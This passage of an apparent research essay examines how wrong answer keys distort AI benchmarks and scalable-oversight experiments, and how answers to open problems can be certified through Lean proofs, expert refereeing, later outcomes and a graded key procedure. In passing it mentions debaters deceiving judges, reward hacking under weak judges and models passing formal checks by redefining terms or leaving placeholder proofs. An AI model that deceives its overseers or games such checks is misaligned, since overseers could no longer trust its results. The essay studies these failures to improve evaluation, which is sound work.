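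An experiment with many wrongly keyed questions would give higher scores to worse methods. Suppose every question has two options, so that when the key is wrong, the other option is right. One judge picks the right option 80% of the time, whether or not the key is correct. Another judge does equally well on questions with correct keys but always makes the same mistake as the question's author on the rest.

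| Wrong keys | Independent judge: score | Independent judge: true accuracy | Deferential judge: score | Deferential judge: true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| 10% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 72% |
| 25% | 65% | 80% | 85% | 60% |

When 25% of the keys are wrong, the deferential judge scores 20 points higher but is 20 points less accurate. A later review changed the problem or answer in a similar share of HLE's text-only items.

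Faulty keys also make good methods harder to detect. If a method improves the independent judge's accuracy by ten points, the score rises by only five when a quarter of the keys are wrong. Experimenters then need about four times as many questions to tell the gain from chance.

Faulty keys distort a related measure in the same way. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compares how well a model does when arguing for the true answer and for the false one. A good method should reward honesty over deception. If the key swaps the two answers, a method that favours honesty appears to favour deception.

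Correcting the key doesn't help with questions whose answers experts dispute. If a debate about oganesson moves a judge from one view to the other, the experimenters can say whether the judge was educated or manipulated only by taking a side. They can still measure how persuasive the debaters are, since that depends only on the judge's choices. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to the truth more often, but they needed a sound key to discover this.

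Experimenters can avoid most of this by using only settled questions, as Khan and colleagues did. The results are then more trustworthy, but they apply to questions that don't require scalable oversight.

### From settled questions to open ones

Bowman and colleagues hope to develop methods reliable enough that supervisors no longer need the experts. The argument for using a method in this way has two premises and a conclusion:

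1. With the method's help, supervisors reached the right answers to questions that experts can settle.
2. Whatever made the method work there will also make it work on questions that experts can't settle.
3. Supervisors who use the method will therefore reach the right answers to those questions too.

A key can support only the first premise. The best reason to believe the second is that a method's benefit holds as the gap in ability between supervisor and model widens. Researchers can test this while they still have a key by pairing weaker supervisors with stronger models. A method that works equally well across a wide range of gaps is unlikely to fail just past the widest one tested.

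Some studies have found trends of this kind. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap. In Engels, Baek and colleagues' *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable debaters were no better at deceiving a judge on one set of questions, while more capable judges were better at resisting deception. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, a weaker judge made reward hacking start sooner, but another round of debate compensated for it.

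A plausible reason for these trends is that people can often recognise a mistake in work they couldn't have done themselves. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people answer mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam. They did worse than a small Qwen model, which got 46% right. When they critiqued the model's answers instead, they were right 53% of the time, and 56% when they critiqued its critiques.

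The training experiment is another reason for optimism. Accuracy under the judge alone peaked and then fell, while accuracy under debate stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because on questions without a key a developer can't see the peak and doesn't know when to stop training. Burns and colleagues had the same difficulty. When they used correct labels to choose the best stopping point, the PGR on their language tasks rose by 15 points.

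Other results get worse as models get stronger. On chess puzzles, the PGR fell as the student grew. Engels and colleagues also calculated the chance of success when each model oversees a slightly stronger one, up to a total gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. At that gap, the stronger side would win ten out of 11 games in an ordinary contest. The calculated success rate was 51.7% for debate but only about 10% for finding malicious code, and both rates were lower for stronger systems.

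It is also unclear whether correcting people on one question helps them with the next. Carro and colleagues asked some participants about a different aspect of the topic they had just read a debate on. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the change was not statistically significant.

Wrong keys make such trends hard to interpret, because harder questions tend to have more wrong keys. If the rows in the table of judges represented easy, medium and hard questions, the independent judge would seem to get worse as the questions got harder. The deferential judge would seem to improve while its true accuracy fell from 78% to 60%. Scores are least reliable on the hardest questions, which matter most for the extrapolation.

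One condition for a debate's success may also be impossible to check without a key. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising right answers before anyone relies on a debate, but this test requires knowing which answers are right. The other condition, that the judge checks the critic's claims, is easier to verify because a person can read the transcript.

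The most serious objection is that a model may learn something other than the truth that matches it on every settled question. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied methods that train a model on easy questions or without any labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reported that one such method could match or exceed human supervision. Canavan and colleagues built tests with distractions, such as a character in the prompt who agrees with one of the answers. The methods often picked up the distraction instead of the truth, and none was reliable on any of the three kinds of challenge in the study.

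A faulty answer key could reward a model for predicting what experts believe instead of what is true. Suppose one model has learned to give the true answer and another has learned to give the answer an expert would write. Where the experts are right, both models give the same answer and score the same. Where the experts are wrong, the key repeats their mistake, so the second model scores higher. Researchers who choose the method with the highest score could therefore end up with a model that imitates experts, and they would find out only on questions where experts' beliefs are unreliable.

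A trend across widening gaps doesn't resolve this objection if experts wrote all the answer keys. The trend better supports extrapolating slightly beyond the tested range than far beyond it, and it is more convincing in mathematics, where someone may later prove the answer, than in a field where expert opinion is the only check.

Researchers can also look for weaker evidence on the open questions themselves. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) relies on the fact that a specialist who doesn't know the answer may still be able to rule out an option. A cardiologist, for example, might not know what disease a patient has but could be sure it isn't heart failure. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When a model answers wrongly, it will pick the excluded option about a third of the time. If it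 picks excluded options on 5% of all questions, it must be wrong on about 15%, so its accuracy is about 85%.

This estimate doesn't require a full key, but it only works if the specialists are right about the options they exclude. They are also likely to exclude the most obviously wrong option, which a strong model would rarely choose, so the estimate would be too high.

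## What would it take to certify the answers to frontier questions?

Researchers can sometimes do without an answer key by setting a question that nobody has answered and judging each new answer when it arrives. Judging is difficult too, and the amount of work depends on whether the answer is checked by a computer, by a referee or against a later event.

### Formal proof

In mathematics, a computer can do most of the certification. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős asked or popularised. All were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

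One of the 68 concerns covering systems. A covering system is a finite list of repeating patterns, each with a different step length, that together include every whole number. These five patterns form one: every 2nd number starting from 0, every 3rd from 0, every 4th from 1, every 6th from 5 and every 12th from 7. Together they repeat every 12 numbers, so anyone can confirm that they work by checking 0 to 11. The conjecture is that some covering system uses only odd step lengths greater than 1. A model could prove this by finding such a system, or disprove it by showing that none exists.

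A program called Comparator compares the model's file with a trusted copy of the conjecture. It accepts the file only if the statement and all its definitions are identical, the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's core checker accepts every step when it rechecks the proof. A model therefore can't pass by redefining "odd" or by filling a gap with Lean's placeholder for unfinished proofs.

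Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the others settled none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra settled five, including a disproof of a conjecture Erdős made in 1931. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

A pass on this test is close to conclusive, but a failure is not, because a model may find an argument and be unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. The November 2026 proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

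Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. If whoever translated the covering problem had forgotten to require different step lengths, taking every third number starting from 0, from 1 and from 2 would settle it, and Comparator would accept the proof. Fifty of the 68 statements came from Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures, and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain.

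Some questions have several reasonable translations. In an earlier project, an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem about the density of a set of numbers, and "density" has more than one definition. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version is still open.

A translation can follow the wording of a problem and still fail to capture its intent. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped Vaught's conjecture for this reason. The conjecture is about how many different countable structures can satisfy a given set of axioms. In the version the collection had adopted, the number is either countable or equal to the number of points on a line. If the continuum hypothesis is true, no infinite size lies between those two, so this version follows immediately. Nobody could disprove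 this version from the usual axioms of mathematics, because those axioms are compatible with the continuum hypothesis.

Checking a short formal statement is still far easier than checking a long proof. It is also the most clearly defined of the tasks that the methods here leave to be done, but it requires someone who knows both the subject and Lean.

### Solutions that a program can check

If someone found an odd covering system, a short program could confirm it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* has 50 unsolved problems whose solutions are likewise hard to find but easy to test. HorizonMath, a similar benchmark, has 101.

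Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement and don't fit this format. Some of those that do may have no solution. If no odd covering system exists, for example, a model that reaches this conclusion has nothing to submit. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable in this sense.

Someone also has to write the checking program, and it can have faults. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. HorizonMath accepts some formulas if they match a known number to many decimal places, which is strong evidence but not a proof. To guard against false passes, Epoch AI requires a mathematician to confirm a solution before it counts in the headline results (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

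### Expert referees

Many proofs are so long that formalising them would take too much work, so people have to check them. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They ran four AI systems on the problems, and 30 specialists refereed the 39 resulting papers without knowing which system had written each one.

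Two or three referees read each paper and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The top two ratings counted as a pass. Referees considered an error minor if they would trust another specialist to fix it without checking the result. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* called the threshold "somewhat murky" and gave the best system's score as six or seven, because some papers fell on the borderline.

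Referees can recognise good answers that an answer key would miss. One problem asked for the probabilities at which an inequality about weighted coin flips always holds. The contributors could prove it only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One AI system proved it for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family that appeared to be new. It also found counterexamples for almost all probabilities above 1/3. All three referees recommended minor revisions. An automatic grader comparing the system's answer with the contributors' would probably have marked it wrong.

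But refereeing is slow, and AI-written proofs make it slower. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to work through routine steps in careful detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Another system's paper on the coin-flip problem depended on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample.

The referees met for two days. If they worked eight hours a day, they spent a combined 480 hours on 39 papers, or about 12 hours per paper. The next model's papers would need the same effort again. An ordinary journal review takes half a year or more.

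### Later outcomes

Some questions can be set before their answers are published. Since 1994 the organisers of CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, have given entrants proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, or are about to measure. The laboratory measurements provide the answer key, so nobody has to guess it, and entrants can't look it up during the contest.

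The wait for answers is short in CASP because the measurements are already under way. A question about which cancer treatment leads to longer survival may take ten years to settle, by which time the models that answered it will be obsolete.

A single outcome that depends partly on chance is also weak evidence of which forecast is better. Suppose patients of a certain kind have a 70% risk of relapse, and a model forecasts 70% while doctors forecast 60%. Statisticians can score such forecasts by the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a relapse as 1 and no relapse as 0. The model's score is better by 0.07 for a patient who relapses and worse by 0.13 for one who doesn't, so on average it is better by only 0.01 per patient. It would take about 340 patients before the model's lead was likely to stand out from chance.

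The people who use a prediction can also change its outcome. If doctors order a biopsy only when they agree with the AI, nobody will learn whether it was right about the other patients, so researchers have to decide in advance which follow-up test each patient gets.

Waiting doesn't help with every question. No future event will show whether a few atoms of oganesson count as terrestrial matter.

### Hundreds of answers at once

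On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results, or about 156, came with a complete Lean certificate. The other 216 need referees, and at First Proof's pace a first full review would take roughly 2,700 hours. The real figure is probably much higher, since First Proof limited its AI-written papers to 12 pages, while OpenAI's release includes a 62-page paper about which equations have solutions in fractions. That paper also depends on two other new results from the release, so a referee would have to judge those too.

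Formal proof saves the most work when a short statement has a long proof. One 199-page paper proves that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. The theorem's statement in Lean is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A specialist can compare them with the intended theorem in a few minutes and let the computer check the proof.

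Someone still has to compare each certificate's formal statement with the original problem. Four days after the release, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which the article calls normal for research mathematics.

A certificate also doesn't make a proof understandable. The release includes a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate computation. Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Mathematicians want more than confirmation that a proof is correct, which is all a benchmark needs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof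 supplement existing practice, and says that authors remain responsible for their claims even after formal or AI-based checking.

Before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians had told AI companies how to publish such results. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks them to formalise proofs as far as possible and to state clearly how much of each paper they have formalised. It also asks them to deposit papers in a repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on this advice. OpenAI set up rules for revising papers, but used its own GitHub repository while it looked for a community-hosted one.

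### A procedure for items that keep a key

Outside mathematics and programming, most hard questions will still need a stored answer. The practices of licensing boards and measurement laboratories, and the failures of past benchmarks, suggest a procedure for certifying that answer.

1. The author records the key, a full solution and every source, and says what finding would show the key to be wrong.
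2. A second expert answers the question without seeing the key. If the answers differ, the two exchange reasons, and a third expert answers without seeing either answer.
3. An editor checks the sources and gives the key a confidence grade.
4. After release, anyone can challenge a key by giving reasons, and the organisers must reply by a set date.
5. A panel with no stake in the benchmark or in any tested model rules on the challenges and publishes its reasons.
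6. The organisers issue a numbered new version with a list of changes, and rescore every model.

Checking the sources behind an answer matters as much as getting a second expert's answer. When the second expert agrees with the author, the editor should check whether both relied on the same source. *OpenFrontiers* excluded one item partly because its answer depended on a single unconfirmed preprint, and another partly because the problem's original wording survives only in later papers.

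NIST divides its values into certified and non-certified ones, and benchmark authors could grade their keys along similar lines.

| Grade | Support for the key | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | A formal proof of the right statement, or two unrelated methods that agree | Counts towards the score |
| B | Two experts who answered separately and relied on different sources | Counts towards the score |
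| C | One expert's work, or several experts who relied on the same source | Reported separately |
| Contested | Qualified experts still disagree after seeing each other's reasons | No score |

The editor would have caught the problem with HLE's ampule question by opening the pharmacopeia chapter that its author cited. The snakefly question would get a C until its author produced the paper that reports nectar feeding, and its grade could then rise. The oganesson question would probably be marked contested, unless its author reworded it to ask about naturally occurring gases, which would change the key to radon.

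The panel should see the competing answers in random order, without labels. It should also review a random sample of unchallenged items, to avoid the bias of checking only conflicts.

When only the key has changed, testers who have kept the models' original answers can rescore them with little effort. When the wording of a question has changed, the models have to answer it again, which may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn its model. The organisers should then label that model's score as belonging to the old version.

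Several benchmarks already follow parts of this procedure.

| Step | Closest example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second answer | GPQA | Only the Diamond subset depended on both specialists agreeing with the key |
| Recorded sources | HLE | Reviewers could skip a rationale that would take over five minutes to verify |
| Confidence grade | HLE-Verified | The groups show whether an item needed repair, not how strong its evidence is |
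| Outside challenge | HLE | The organisers judged objections to their own benchmark |
| Independent panel | First Proof | The referees judged models' answers, and only one expert checked each human solution |
| Numbered versions and rescoring | FrontierMath | Few models have published scores on both versions |

The independent panel is the step furthest from current practice. Exam boards also lacked independent review until courts and outside experts began to rule on disputed answer keys. A panel might cost little to set up, since several benchmarks could share one in each subject.

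### What published guidance asks for

Guidance for benchmark authors covers some of these steps, but much of it concerns other problems. *BetterBench* (2024), by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, lists 46 good practices, from a benchmark's design to its retirement, and rates 24 benchmarks against them. It recommends that authors involve experts in the subject, document how they collected their data, and give users a contact and a way to send feedback. These practices make errors less likely and easier to report. HLE's organisers recruited specialists, described their process and rewarded people who reported mistakes, yet experts still disagreed with about 15% of the keys.

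The Agentic Benchmark Checklist addresses answer keys more directly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues published it in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) for tests in which models carry out tasks, such as repairing software. It calls for verifying the reference answers, confirming that each task is solvable and keeping the answers out of the model's reach. It also calls for checking that a model can pass the test only by doing the task. The paper's examples include a customer-service benchmark that counted some empty responses as successes. An author who followed this checklist would have found many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro.

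*Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, reviews 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Its eight recommendations include defining the ability precisely, choosing representative questions, preparing for leaked answers and analysing the models' errors. Analysing errors can reveal some wrong answers in the key, but the advice is mainly about asking the right questions. A test of chemical knowledge could have a precise definition and representative questions, and still have the wrong answer in its key for a fifth of them.

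NIST's 2026 documents are mostly for people who run benchmarks and interpret the results. A draft from January, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the scores. A second report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, shows how to estimate a model's performance on the wider set of questions a benchmark represents. The calculation starts from answers that have already been marked, so a question with a wrong key looks unusually hard. Benchmark authors would get more help with their keys from NIST's rule for its reference materials, which requires independent confirmation of a value based on a single method.

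### The cost in expert hours

The most obvious objection to certification is its cost. The table gives an estimate for a test of 300 items, leaving out the time to write the questions. It assumes that:

- a specialist needs five hours to answer a question;
- a quarter of the candidate items fail, so the organisers start with 400;
- the second expert disagrees with the key on 30% of the items, about the rate among GPQA's specialists;
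- outsiders challenge 10% of the final items, and three panel members spend four hours each on every challenge.

| Work | Items | Hours per item | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second expert answers without the key | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| An editor checks the sources | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| The author and second expert discuss a mismatch | 120 | 2 | 240 |
| A third expert answers without the key | 120 | 5 | 600 |
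| The panel rules on challenges | 30 | 12 | 360 |
| A new expert re-solves a random sample | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Total | | | 3,850 |

That is about 13 hours for each item in the final test, or roughly two years of full-time work in total. At $150 an hour, the work would cost about $580,000. HLE's organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for questions alone.

The total certification time depends mostly on how long a question takes to answer. If each question takes t hours, the total is 1,000 + 570t hours. That would be about 1,600 hours for one-hour questions and about 12,400 for 20-hour questions.

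Refereeing each model's answers instead of certifying a key would save time only at first. At First Proof's rate of 12 hours per paper, marking one model's answers to 300 problems would take about 3,700 hours, almost as long as certifying the key. The referees would have to start again for the next model, while a certified key can be used to score any number of models.

The random sample provides the evidence for the certificate. If the experts re-solve 50 of the 300 items and find no wrong keys, up to about 5% of all the keys could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to re-solve about 190 items. Most organisers would probably accept 5% and publish the figure with the scores.

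### Too few experts

The right expert won't always agree to check answers for pay, but contributors could answer each other's questions. If 100 specialists each write four questions and answer four of the others' without seeing the key, each will spend about 20 hours answering, and together they will complete the work in the largest line of the table. Organisers could make this a condition of a prize or co-authorship.

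Models can also reduce the number of questions people have to check. Authors who want only questions that current models miss should filter out the others before paying for certification. In the earlier example with 1,000 submissions, this would cut the second experts' work by about three quarters. But filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong keys, so it is essential that experts answer the remaining questions without seeing the keys.

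AI models can do a first review. They found many of FrontierMath's errors after human reviewers had missed them, and a model that points to a faulty step may save a specialist hours. But a model shouldn't count as the second expert, because it may make the same mistake as the question's author. If the only people who can answer a question are the author's collaborators, the key should get a C until someone finds a different kind of evidence.

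### Keeping private items private

Outsiders can challenge an answer key only if it is published, but developers can then train on it. The organisers could resolve much of this conflict by publishing a random part of the test. Suppose they release 60 of the 300 items each year and replace them with new ones. If outsiders find three wrong keys among the 60, the organisers can expect about 12 among the 240 still private, and they know it's time for another review. Certifying the 60 replacements would take about 770 hours a year.

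For the private items, the organisers could give outside reviewers access under a confidentiality agreement. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer key on the day of release, which would let anyone confirm later that the answers haven't changed. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the answers if the organisers mix in a secret random string.

Questions can leak while people are still preparing the test. First Proof's contributors could not discuss their problems with an AI system unless the provider kept none of the data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so the organisers could not find out beforehand whether it would solve the problems.

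### The pull towards easier questions

A more serious objection is that the hardest questions are the most likely to fail certification. Suppose half of the 400 candidates are moderately hard and half are very hard, and the experts certify 190 of the first group and 110 of the second. A model that gets 95% of the moderately hard questions and 60% of the very hard ones right would score about 78% on all 400 candidates, but about 82% on the 300 certified questions.

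FrontierMath shows signs of this, since Epoch AI's correction removed a much larger share of the hardest problems than of the others. Methods without a key have the same difficulty. First Proof used only problems with a proof of at most eight pages, and FrontierMath Erdős can include only conjectures that are practical to state in Lean.

The organisers can at least measure the effect by rating each question's difficulty before certification and reporting how many fail at each level. Readers can then weight the results by the original proportions, which brings the score in the example back to 78%. This correction assumes that the very hard questions that passed are like those that failed. They may not be, since a question can fail because it is at the limit of current knowledge.

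The failed questions are still useful. Organisers could ask models the contested and C-grade questions, including ones like the 689 that HLE-Verified set aside as uncertain, and store the dated answers unmarked. Some of those questions will never have an answer, but when a new measurement or proof settles one, the organisers can mark the stored answers, knowing that no model copied them from a key.
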